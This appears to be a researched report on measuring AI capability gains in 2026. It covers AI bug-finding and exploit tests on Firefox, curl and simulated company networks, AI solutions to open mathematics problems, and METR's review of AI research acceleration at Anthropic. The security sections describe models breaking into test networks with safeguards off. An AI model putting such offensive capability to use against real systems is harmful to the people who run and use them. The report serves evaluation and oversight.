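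Mozilla's experience supported this. Opus 4.6 had helped it fix 22 security bugs in one version of Firefox, and an early version of Mythos Preview led to 271 fixes in another, according to a Mozilla statement quoted in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026). The counts come from separate searches, and a longer or wider search finds more bugs, so the model was not necessarily 12 times better. Mozilla also said that an elite human researcher could have found every bug it had seen, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

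Stenberg was much less impressed. Someone with access ran Mythos Preview on curl for him, and he received the results on 6 May. The model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's security team accepted only one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms, and one was an ordinary bug. The model also described about 20 ordinary bugs, with hardly any mistakes. Stenberg concluded that the excitement was "primarily marketing" and said he had no evidence that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier AI tools. He added that this was only one project and that all modern models were good at the task.

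curl was an unusually hard test, because earlier AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 fixes in it. But flaws remained to be found. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a later release fixed a record 18, one of them 25 years old, after a community effort that followed the scan. The scan had apparently missed most of them. One run of a model is not the most it can find, and many people took part in the later search. Even so, the result counts against the idea that Mythos Preview was far ahead at finding flaws in every kind of software.

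### What the benchmarks could show

Anthropic's older security tests had little room left to show a gain. Cybench is a set of puzzles in which the solver must break into a small system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the puzzles Anthropic used, in all ten attempts at each. CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a short description, was more informative. Mythos Preview succeeded on 83% of its 1,507 tasks, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6, so it failed about half as often. Chance would typically shift the gap by less than two percentage points.

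In May, METR estimated the model's time horizon at at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval was wide partly because only five of the 228 tasks were that long.

METR's figure therefore could not show whether the model was ahead of the trend. If time horizons doubled every four months, the trend would rise from Opus 4.6's estimated 12 hours in early February to about 17 hours by 7 April. A jump equal to another six months of progress would bring that to 48 hours. Both values are within the interval.

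Anthropic built its own version of the capability index, mostly from private benchmarks, and compared how fast its models' scores rose before and after a bend in the trend. With the bend at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the bend at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of about 4.3, but the later slope depends on just two models released two months apart. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview appeared to be above the old trend, with large error bars because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

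Ramez Naam, with help from a Claude model, converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch AI's public scale and got a less impressive result. That conversion is also uncertain, because at least one older model's score on his chart did not match the public figure. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the old trend. This fits a one-time jump by an exceptional model at least as well as it fits a lasting acceleration. However, METR later found that Anthropic had sped up from October 2025, which makes an acceleration more plausible. Either way, a general index was a poor check on claims about a single skill such as security.

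### Was the alarm misplaced?

Some critics, including the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, called the alarm over Mythos Preview misplaced. Critics also pointed out that Anthropic was reporting on its own product. It was raising money on the strength of its models, and most outsiders could not check its claims because it had restricted access.

The strongest technical objection was to a test on Firefox. Anthropic gave models a collection of crashes and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Mythos Preview fully succeeded in 72% of attempts, while in earlier work Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred. But the test left out some of the browser's normal defences, and nearly every success used the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws, the success rate fell to 4.4%. Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models,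 but the 72% figure is a poor guide to how often it could break into an up-to-date browser.

Another analysis found that much smaller, openly available models could identify many of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. That would weaken the claim that Mythos Preview had a unique ability. The extent depends on how much help the smaller models had, because recognising a flaw in a short piece of code is easier than searching a whole program for it.

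Commercial interest is a good reason to check a company's claims, but it doesn't make them false. Anthropic itself published the result with the two flaws removed, and withholding a model from most customers costs money. Mozilla's fixes were also real changes to a widely used browser.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model itself rather than relying on Anthropic's results. In April, its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a 73% success rate on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attacker must complete 32 linked steps to take control. It estimated that this would take a person 20 hours.

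Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had finished it. Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts. If Mythos Preview were no better than Opus 4.6, the chance that all three successes would go to Mythos Preview would be about 11%. The average number of completed steps is more informative, and it rose from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview, a smaller gain than the first complete attacks suggest.

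The institute called the model a step up in a field that "was already rapidly improving". The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulated industrial equipment. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model could attack a well-defended company.

Later tests made Anthropic's main claim more convincing. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. On 1 December, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest network in every completed run. The network was hardened and had no deliberate way in, but a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. It also had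 no active defenders, and the models' safeguards were off.

Marcus and other critics were therefore wrong if they meant the danger was imaginary. They had a better argument that Mythos Preview was not unique, since OpenAI's models had passed much harder tests within eight months. The tests are weaker evidence about ordinary software bugs. When an AI tool scanned curl in November, 41 of its 45 findings were real, but Stenberg described them in *curl on OSS-Scanner* as mostly theoretical problems that users had never run into.

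### Who gave the earliest signal

| Source | When the evidence appeared | When the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| systemd developer | Late 2025 | 26 March 2026 |
| Linux kernel maintainers | From the start of 2026 | Late March |
| curl maintainers | March | From 26 March |
| Anthropic's staff and tests | From 24 February | 7 April |
| AI Security Institute | April | April |
| METR's time horizon | By May | May |

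Kroah-Hartman and Stenberg spoke publicly 12 days before Anthropic's announcement. On 3 April, Willison quoted Stenberg's description of a "plain security report tsunami", with less slop and many good reports. These were the earliest reliable public reports that people were using AI to find real flaws on a large scale. They had little to do with Mythos Preview, which only Anthropic and a few outsiders had used by then. Anthropic's staff had the earliest evidence about that model, but outsiders could not test it until April.

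The general trend appeared earlier in benchmarks. By the time the security reports sent to curl improved, models had been making progress on the institute's expert-level puzzles for most of a year. Anyone who relied only on maintainers' accounts in 2025 would have concluded that AI was useless for finding security flaws, although skilled users were already using it to find them. The puzzles could not show when ordinary users would start sending valid reports, which maintainers learned from their inboxes. But the kernel's maintainers had been seeing the change for almost three months before Tarreau published any counts, in a comment under a news article.

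## Mathematicians' reports, false and true

Maintainers could spend hours checking a security report, and a real bug often turned out not to matter. Mathematicians can check a single report more completely, because a computer can often verify a proof and a literature search can show whether someone had already found it. In October 2025, OpenAI staff said GPT-5 had solved ten open problems, but the solutions were already in print. By January 2026 AI was solving problems of this kind, and in November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers.

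### Ten solutions already in print

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, some of them curiosities and others central to their fields. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, has collected them on a website since 2023. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified 10 problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on 11 more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" (eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*).

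Bloom quickly called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had not known about. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) had reported the correction by 20 October, and Weil deleted his post.

The answers were right, but Weil had not checked that they were new. Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate, but Weil introduced an error by changing it to "previously unsolved". A proof checker would not have caught this, because it checks only whether a proof is correct.

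Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two AI enthusiasts in their early twenties, made the same mistake that Christmas. Barreto announced that a model had solved Problem 333 by itself, and a few hours later another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted that he had now fallen for this twice. A Google DeepMind team ran its Gemini model on 700 supposedly open problems and reported four new solutions separately from nine old ones that people had forgotten.

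### The first true reports

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, which asks when certain numbers are divisible by others. Aristotle, a tool from the startup Harmonic, verified the logic, and nobody could find an earlier proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when told a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problems seem easier. A benchmark that didn't word its prompts this way could have missed what the model could do.

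Dahlgren (2026) reports in *AI for mathematics* that AI had helped to solve about 50 Erdős problems by late March. That number overstates the achievement. Adamczewski and Bloom write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and needed only simple changes to well-known techniques.

The unit distance problem, which is well known and hard, asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved this with a construction based on algebraic number theory, a branch of mathematics distant from the problem. Nine leading mathematicians confirmed the proof in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that if a human had submitted it to a top journal,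 "I would have recommended acceptance without any hesitation". His opinion carries weight because judging finished proofs is part of a mathematician's job.

Verification was much simpler for the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns polynomial maps. These are rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Each map has a determinant that shows how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture held that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can reverse the first. On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample in three dimensions that he had found with Claude Fable 5. To check such an example, a person calculates the determinant and confirms that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it can't be reversed. The mathematician Terence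 Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the example was extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search.

A long proof takes far more work to check by computer. The unit distance proof was 18 pages, but its version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to prove a deep result that the paper could cite (Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)). Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, already in Lean. The language's community certified it the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

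### What FrontierMath showed, and when

Benchmarks gave the earlier warning, since GPT-5 Pro was solving some problems written to challenge top experts before it had a confirmed solution to an open problem. In the autumn of 2025, around the time of Weil's false claim, it solved six of the 48 problems (13%) in FrontierMath's hardest tier in a single run, and eight over two runs. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the problems, but five of the eight solved were among the other 20 (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*).

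FrontierMath could not show when models would start solving open problems, because someone already knew the answer to every question in it. Barreto and Price's report in January was the first to show that models had started doing so. Early in 2026 Epoch AI launched a separate benchmark of problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. The same two enthusiasts got the first solution on it, from GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that, in controlled tests Epoch ran after hearing of the solution, Gemini 3.1 Pro, another version of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 could also solve the problem at least some of the time.

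The original FrontierMath benchmark showed very rapid progress, but models soon solved too many of its problems for it to measure further gains. In the GPT-5 period, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated that the many models whose runs it had collected would together solve less than 70% of the problems, however many times they tried. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Todd, who was more optimistic than most forecasters, had expected 32% by the end of that year.

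Epoch AI and Bloom had by then built a harder test, FrontierMath Erdős, from 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with no human help and a budget of $300, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

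Epoch's general index barely showed this difference. Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, although Astra's score of 170 on the mathematics version of the index was a record (Epoch AI's *AI in math*). Astra could clearly solve its two problems reliably, so its two solutions against none were not just lucky attempts. When Epoch AI repeated the test, Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four.

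### One success and the rate of success

A single verified proof shows that a model can solve at least one problem of that kind, even if its average score is low. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" and says that a fixed set of problems provides something of a "denominator", the number of problems against which to count the successes.

Readers can infer almost nothing from a success about how often a model succeeds unless they know how many problems it tried. Suppose one company's model solves 1% of the open problems it tries. If the company tries 400, the chance of at least one solution is 98%. If another company's model solves half of its problems and the company tries only ten, the chance is 99.9%. Both companies will almost certainly have a solution to announce, so an announcement barely helps readers distinguish a 1% success rate from a 50% one.

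Tao similarly complained in a 2026 lecture, which Adamczewski and Bloom summarise, that companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost, the amount of human guidance and how much of the solution was already in the literature. For example, OpenAI announced ten new results on 1 August and said each had cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%.

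For its next release, OpenAI disclosed how many problems it had given the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that on 6 October OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. The table compares this with other attempts in which the number of problems is known.

| Date | Problems attempted | Solved | Share |
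|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 700 Erdős problems marked as open (Google DeepMind) | 4 | 0.6% |
| May 2026 | 353 formal statements of Erdős problems (Google DeepMind) | 9 | 2.5% |
| September 2026 | 68 important Erdős conjectures (GPT-6 Astra, one attempt each) | 2 | 3% |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems (OpenAI) | 372, some only in part | 9% |
| October 2026 | 10 research problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages (GPT-6 Astra) | 7 | 70% |

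These rates do not show a trend, because the problems differ so much in difficulty. The last row comes from First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model solved six or seven of ten problems in the project's previous round, in June. In October, a more elaborate system built on Astra solved nine and cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra alone.

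The rates also depend on what counts as solved. OpenAI says it fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, or about 6% of the 4,000. Google DeepMind's nine statements came from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider only four of those unambiguously resolved.

Astra's successes were concentrated in a few problems, which its average score of 3% doesn't show. In repeated attempts, it solved two problems every time and three others some of the time, and it failed in all 172 completed attempts at 56 more. Someone with one of the first two problems would have found the model completely reliable, while most people with one of the other problems would have found it useless.

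The amount of human help is harder to measure. OpenAI says almost all its October results came from a single AI agent and a single prompt (Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026)), but it published the prompts for only ten of them. People also chose the problems. A model that needs an expert to pick a promising problem and check the answer can still transform mathematics, but it is less capable than one that does both alone.

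### From single reports to a count

One way to turn anecdotes into a measurement is to count how many problems have been solved from a list drawn up in advance. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tried this in August with several well-known lists. AI had helped solve three of the listed problems that year, including the Jacobian conjecture, and METR called this weak evidence of an acceleration.

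Ben Green's list of 100 problems was too short to show much. Mathematicians had solved just under two of them a year, and three were solved between December 2025 and mid-August 2026, counting one that was only half solved. At the old rate, there was about an 11% chance of three or more in that time. The much longer Erdős list showed a clearer rise, but METR had only rough dates for the solutions, and the rate had already gone up in 2024 for reasons METR could not explain.

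By December the change was far too large to be chance. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), published that month, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and recorded when each was resolved. Of the 100 most-discussed problems, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four.

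Ranking by mentions is sensible because it doesn't depend on which problems AI companies chose to announce, and it allows a comparison with earlier decades. But it measures fame more than importance, and it could undercount old solutions if problems drop out of the ranking once people stop discussing them. Even if the count had missed four out of every five earlier solutions, the record year would have had 20, or ten in six months, and 32 would still be more than three times as many.

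The count is also evidence against the claim that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release.

The rise doesn't prove that capability itself jumped. A problem counts as solved only when the whole proof is complete, so steady progress can produce a sudden burst of solutions, as in the ten-step task. Part of the increase also came from AI companies aiming their models at famous problems. The count is better evidence that AI's contribution to mathematics jumped, from small in 2025 to enormous by the end of 2026.

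Measurements can go out of date quickly, as they did for Bloom's list. Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures under test conditions. Two months later, by 29 October, 17 had been solved, many of them in OpenAI's release (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)). The original 3% was a fair estimate of what one model could do for $300 a problem, but it poorly predicted what a stronger model would soon do.

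Scores and counts don't show how original the solutions are. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised a construction from his own work in OpenAI's solutions to two completely different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". Only someone who knew the construction could have noticed that the model had reused it, or judged how surprising the new uses were.

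## Staff surveys and inside access at Anthropic

A claim that AI is speeding up a company's research can't be checked by computer the way a mathematical proof can. The company's staff are best placed to notice a speedup, but the company has an interest in what they say. In early 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. In November, after eleven weeks of access to internal data, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

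### A threshold for faster research

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists developments that would require further safety measures from the company, including AI that greatly speeds up AI research. If each model helps build the next, capabilities could improve faster than the company can develop safeguards.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the two conditions in the policy that took effect in July 2026. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate reached before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that AI is the cause of the speedup, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

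This threshold is for an acceleration, the kind of change individual users are worst at noticing. Applying it also takes a lot of judgement, because someone has to choose the baseline period, the scale of capability and how much credit to give AI. Since expected progress counts, Anthropic can meet the threshold before any score shows a doubling.

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic's main question was the narrower one of whether a model could do the whole job of an entry-level researcher there.

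### From tests to opinions

A low score on Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills was good evidence that a model could not do a researcher's job. A high score was harder to interpret, because the job also includes choosing what to study and noticing when a result looks wrong. Once models came close to full marks, the tests could no longer rule out the dangerous possibility that a model could do the job, so Anthropic asked the people who used the models for their assessments.

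The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in November 2025, already showed the tests close to saturation. Comments collected by wunan on the forum LessWrong also give the card's figures for self-reported uplift. Among heavy users on the staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their productivity and the mean was that it more than tripled it, so a few people must have reported very large gains. One commenter suspected the numbers were inflated, and another didn't believe them, citing METR's trial in which programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

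The estimates kept rising. Staff put the gain from Claude Mythos Preview at about four times, and by October 2026 they said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the last figure came from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated that figure as very loose evidence.

Constant exaggeration by staff wouldn't explain the sixfold rise from two to 12, but a change in method might explain some of it. The first number is a median among selected heavy users, and the last is an average of whoever answered a Slack message. The Slack respondents could also see how colleagues had voted, so their answers weren't independent. Technical workers in METR's spring survey described a much slower rise. Looking back, they thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025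 and twice as valuable a year later, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

### The survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields because it understood that field best. Its main evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research was the staff survey.

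The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted the other five and concluded that they had been judging a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

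METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found that the survey could not support that conclusion. An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% had to give the same answer. The survey would have been unanimous even if all 16 had put the chance at 30%, which is not a very low risk.

The survey's wording was also leading. Its title included ASL-4, the stricter safety level at stake, and staff read in the first line that their answers would help decide whether that level applied. The main question appeared under a heading about which abilities of a junior researcher "we don't expect to see" in the model within three months. METR thought this could lead people to understate what the model could do.

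METR also had a minor objection to the follow-up. If some people misread the question and answered too high, while others misread it and answered too low, contacting only the first group corrects the errors in one direction and leaves the rest. METR saw summaries of the conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

One of the five did not give a direct answer even after follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. METR treated this as a significant flaw in the original version of its review. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

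The survey's small sample was a weakness, but the wording of its question mattered more. If one employee in ten believed the model met the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 19% of the time. A larger sample would make that less likely, but answers to the same question still would not have distinguished a 1% chance from a 45% chance.

Even if the question had been well worded, staff would have had to make a judgement they had little chance to practise. They see every day what a model can do with their current tools, but rarely find out what it could have done with three more months of work on those tools. METR was especially doubtful about the answers of people who had spent little time with the model.

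METR also objected to the question itself, because an AI that ran every experiment and wrote all the code while people chose the direction could speed up progress enormously without replacing a whole researcher. The July policy's test of the overall pace of progress covers that case.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The absence of such anecdotes is sound evidence because, with so many users, someone would probably have noticed and said so. But Anthropic did not have that evidence when it released the model. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report.

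It recommended surveying more staff, letting them answer with any percentage, wording the questions neutrally and recording how long each person had used the model. It also recommended that Anthropic track earlier signs of acceleration, such as how efficient its algorithms were becoming and how much it was spending on research.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR saw much more of this kind of data in the autumn. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff examined Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and held about 15 interviews (Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026)). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

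Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at about double their earlier pace, which METR measured between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

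METR could date each model from the day most employees got access to it, so it could include models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone would also fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. The internal models that followed are hard to reconcile with that account, and the newest one raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

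The interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Many of the benchmarks were also close to saturation. Anthropic's progress had been relatively slow before late 2025, which could make the later pace look more exceptional.

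With models from all developers included, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A ratio of 1.4 would put Anthropic well below its threshold of 2. The 1.9 estimate is too uncertain to show whether the company had reached the threshold, because its interval includes values above and below 2.

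### How much of it was AI

The second condition in the policy, that AI is plausibly the cause, is even harder to measure. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 and called the figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest of these. Anthropic's staff had no agreed view.

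The guess matters for the threshold. If the pace is 1.9 times the old pace and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace. The policy requires only that the speed-up be plausibly attributable to AI, not that AI account for the full doubling, so careful readers of the same figures could disagree about whether Anthropic had met the threshold.

In interviews, staff described how AI might be speeding up their work. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. This report is more useful than "12 times faster" because Anthropic could count the experiments. Staff also described "signs of life" in AI doing important parts of model training by itself, but METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to training without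 people.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Cotra's calculation shows how staff could work 12 times faster while the models improve only twice as fast. In her account, overall capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add. If better algorithms contribute one unit of growth a year and extra compute contributes between half a unit and one unit, algorithms would have to contribute between 2.5 and 3 units to double total growth without adding compute any faster.

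Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI doesn't increase the supply of compute. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so nine times the labour brings only three times the progress. The table applies these assumptions to several estimates of how much AI multiplies researchers' labour.

| Researchers' output | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
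|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 to 1.4 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 12 times | 3.5 times | 2.2 to 2.6 times |

Cotra adds that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the gain in labour has to keep growing to sustain the same pace. She estimates that doubling progress now requires researchers to be about ten times faster. She notes that this is close to what Anthropic's staff say, though the match is weak support for their claim, because her calculation starts from METR's finding that progress had doubled, and a different but equally reasonable assumption about experiments would change the answer greatly. Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

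The first row of the table comes from a different kind of evidence. In an analysis that METR (2026) published in July, its researcher Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's statement that its code output had risen eightfold. He asked what this implied about researchers, who can move time between coding and other work. Suppose they used to spend half their time on code and now divide it in the best way. If AI makes coding g times faster, and σ measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work, then:

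increase in code = 2g^σ / (1 + g^(σ − 1))

With the increase set to eight, we can calculate the speed-up in coding for any value of σ, then use that speed-up to calculate the gain in the researchers' total output.

| σ | Speed-up in coding | Researchers' output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code is a poor substitute) | 23 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 (code is a good substitute) | 4.8 times | 2.9 times |

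People will write eight times as much code after a modest speed-up if code is a good substitute for other work, but only after an extremely large one if it is a poor substitute. The size of the speed-up and the ease of substitution nearly offset each other, so the gain in output is close to threefold in every row. The speed-up a programmer feels while coding can therefore be anywhere from five to 23 times, and an observer can infer very little from it about the value of the work.

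The method uses a count instead of an opinion, but it assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old, so code that nobody needed would make the result too high. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. His estimate covers the second quarter of 2026, so it doesn't contradict a larger gain from October's better models.

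### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's account, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions.

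| What outsiders can see | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|
| METR's estimate of the overall pace | Estimates of progress in algorithms |
| The rise in index scores, with its interval | Key intermediate measures of research progress |
| METR's guess at AI's share | Most of the reasons for that guess |
| A general description of how staff use AI | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models |

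Outsiders can test the public models and recalculate the index for them, but they can't test the internal models that made a lasting acceleration look likely. They also have little evidence beyond METR's statements on whether AI is the cause. METR accepted that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

That judgement deserves considerable weight. METR had shown in its trial that programmers overestimate how much AI helps them, and it had found the February survey inadequate, so it did not routinely endorse insiders' impressions. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models, mostly for analysing data.

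METR disclosed limits to its independence. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also depends on companies for access, and acknowledged that it could lose some of that access by criticising redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

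Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the conclusions harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. That is a legitimate reason to keep the details from the public, but it doesn't explain why a government or a second evaluator bound to secrecy could not see them. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full report.

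### How the company's statements changed

Anthropic's public statements moved from denying that it had reached the threshold to accepting that it had in about three months.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's risk report: AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Late September | System card for Claude Opus 5.5: a speed-up of at least 1.5 times |
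| 2 November | Amended share filing: Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR: probably about twice the earlier pace |
| 10 November | Another amended filing: Anthropic has met the threshold |

The August statement was more definite than the evidence behind it. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the risk report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", a sentence the public did not see. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

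METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. No measurement available in August could distinguish 1.97 from 2, so a policy that depended on the difference let the company choose what to announce.

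*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing of 2 November, which based its warning on internal estimates and expectations for future models. On 6 November, Cotra argued that METR's findings showed Anthropic had met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on its overall rate of progress and, again, on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". It did not concede that its existing models had already doubled the pace.

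### Whether insiders deserved more belief

Mowshowitz was surprised that anyone was surprised, because people inside the companies had been saying loudly that AI was speeding up research and that little time was left. He thinks outsiders should have assumed these people were reacting to the private evidence. Brinsa recounts that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors and urged AI companies to slow down. Yet Ryan Greenblatt, a well-known AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

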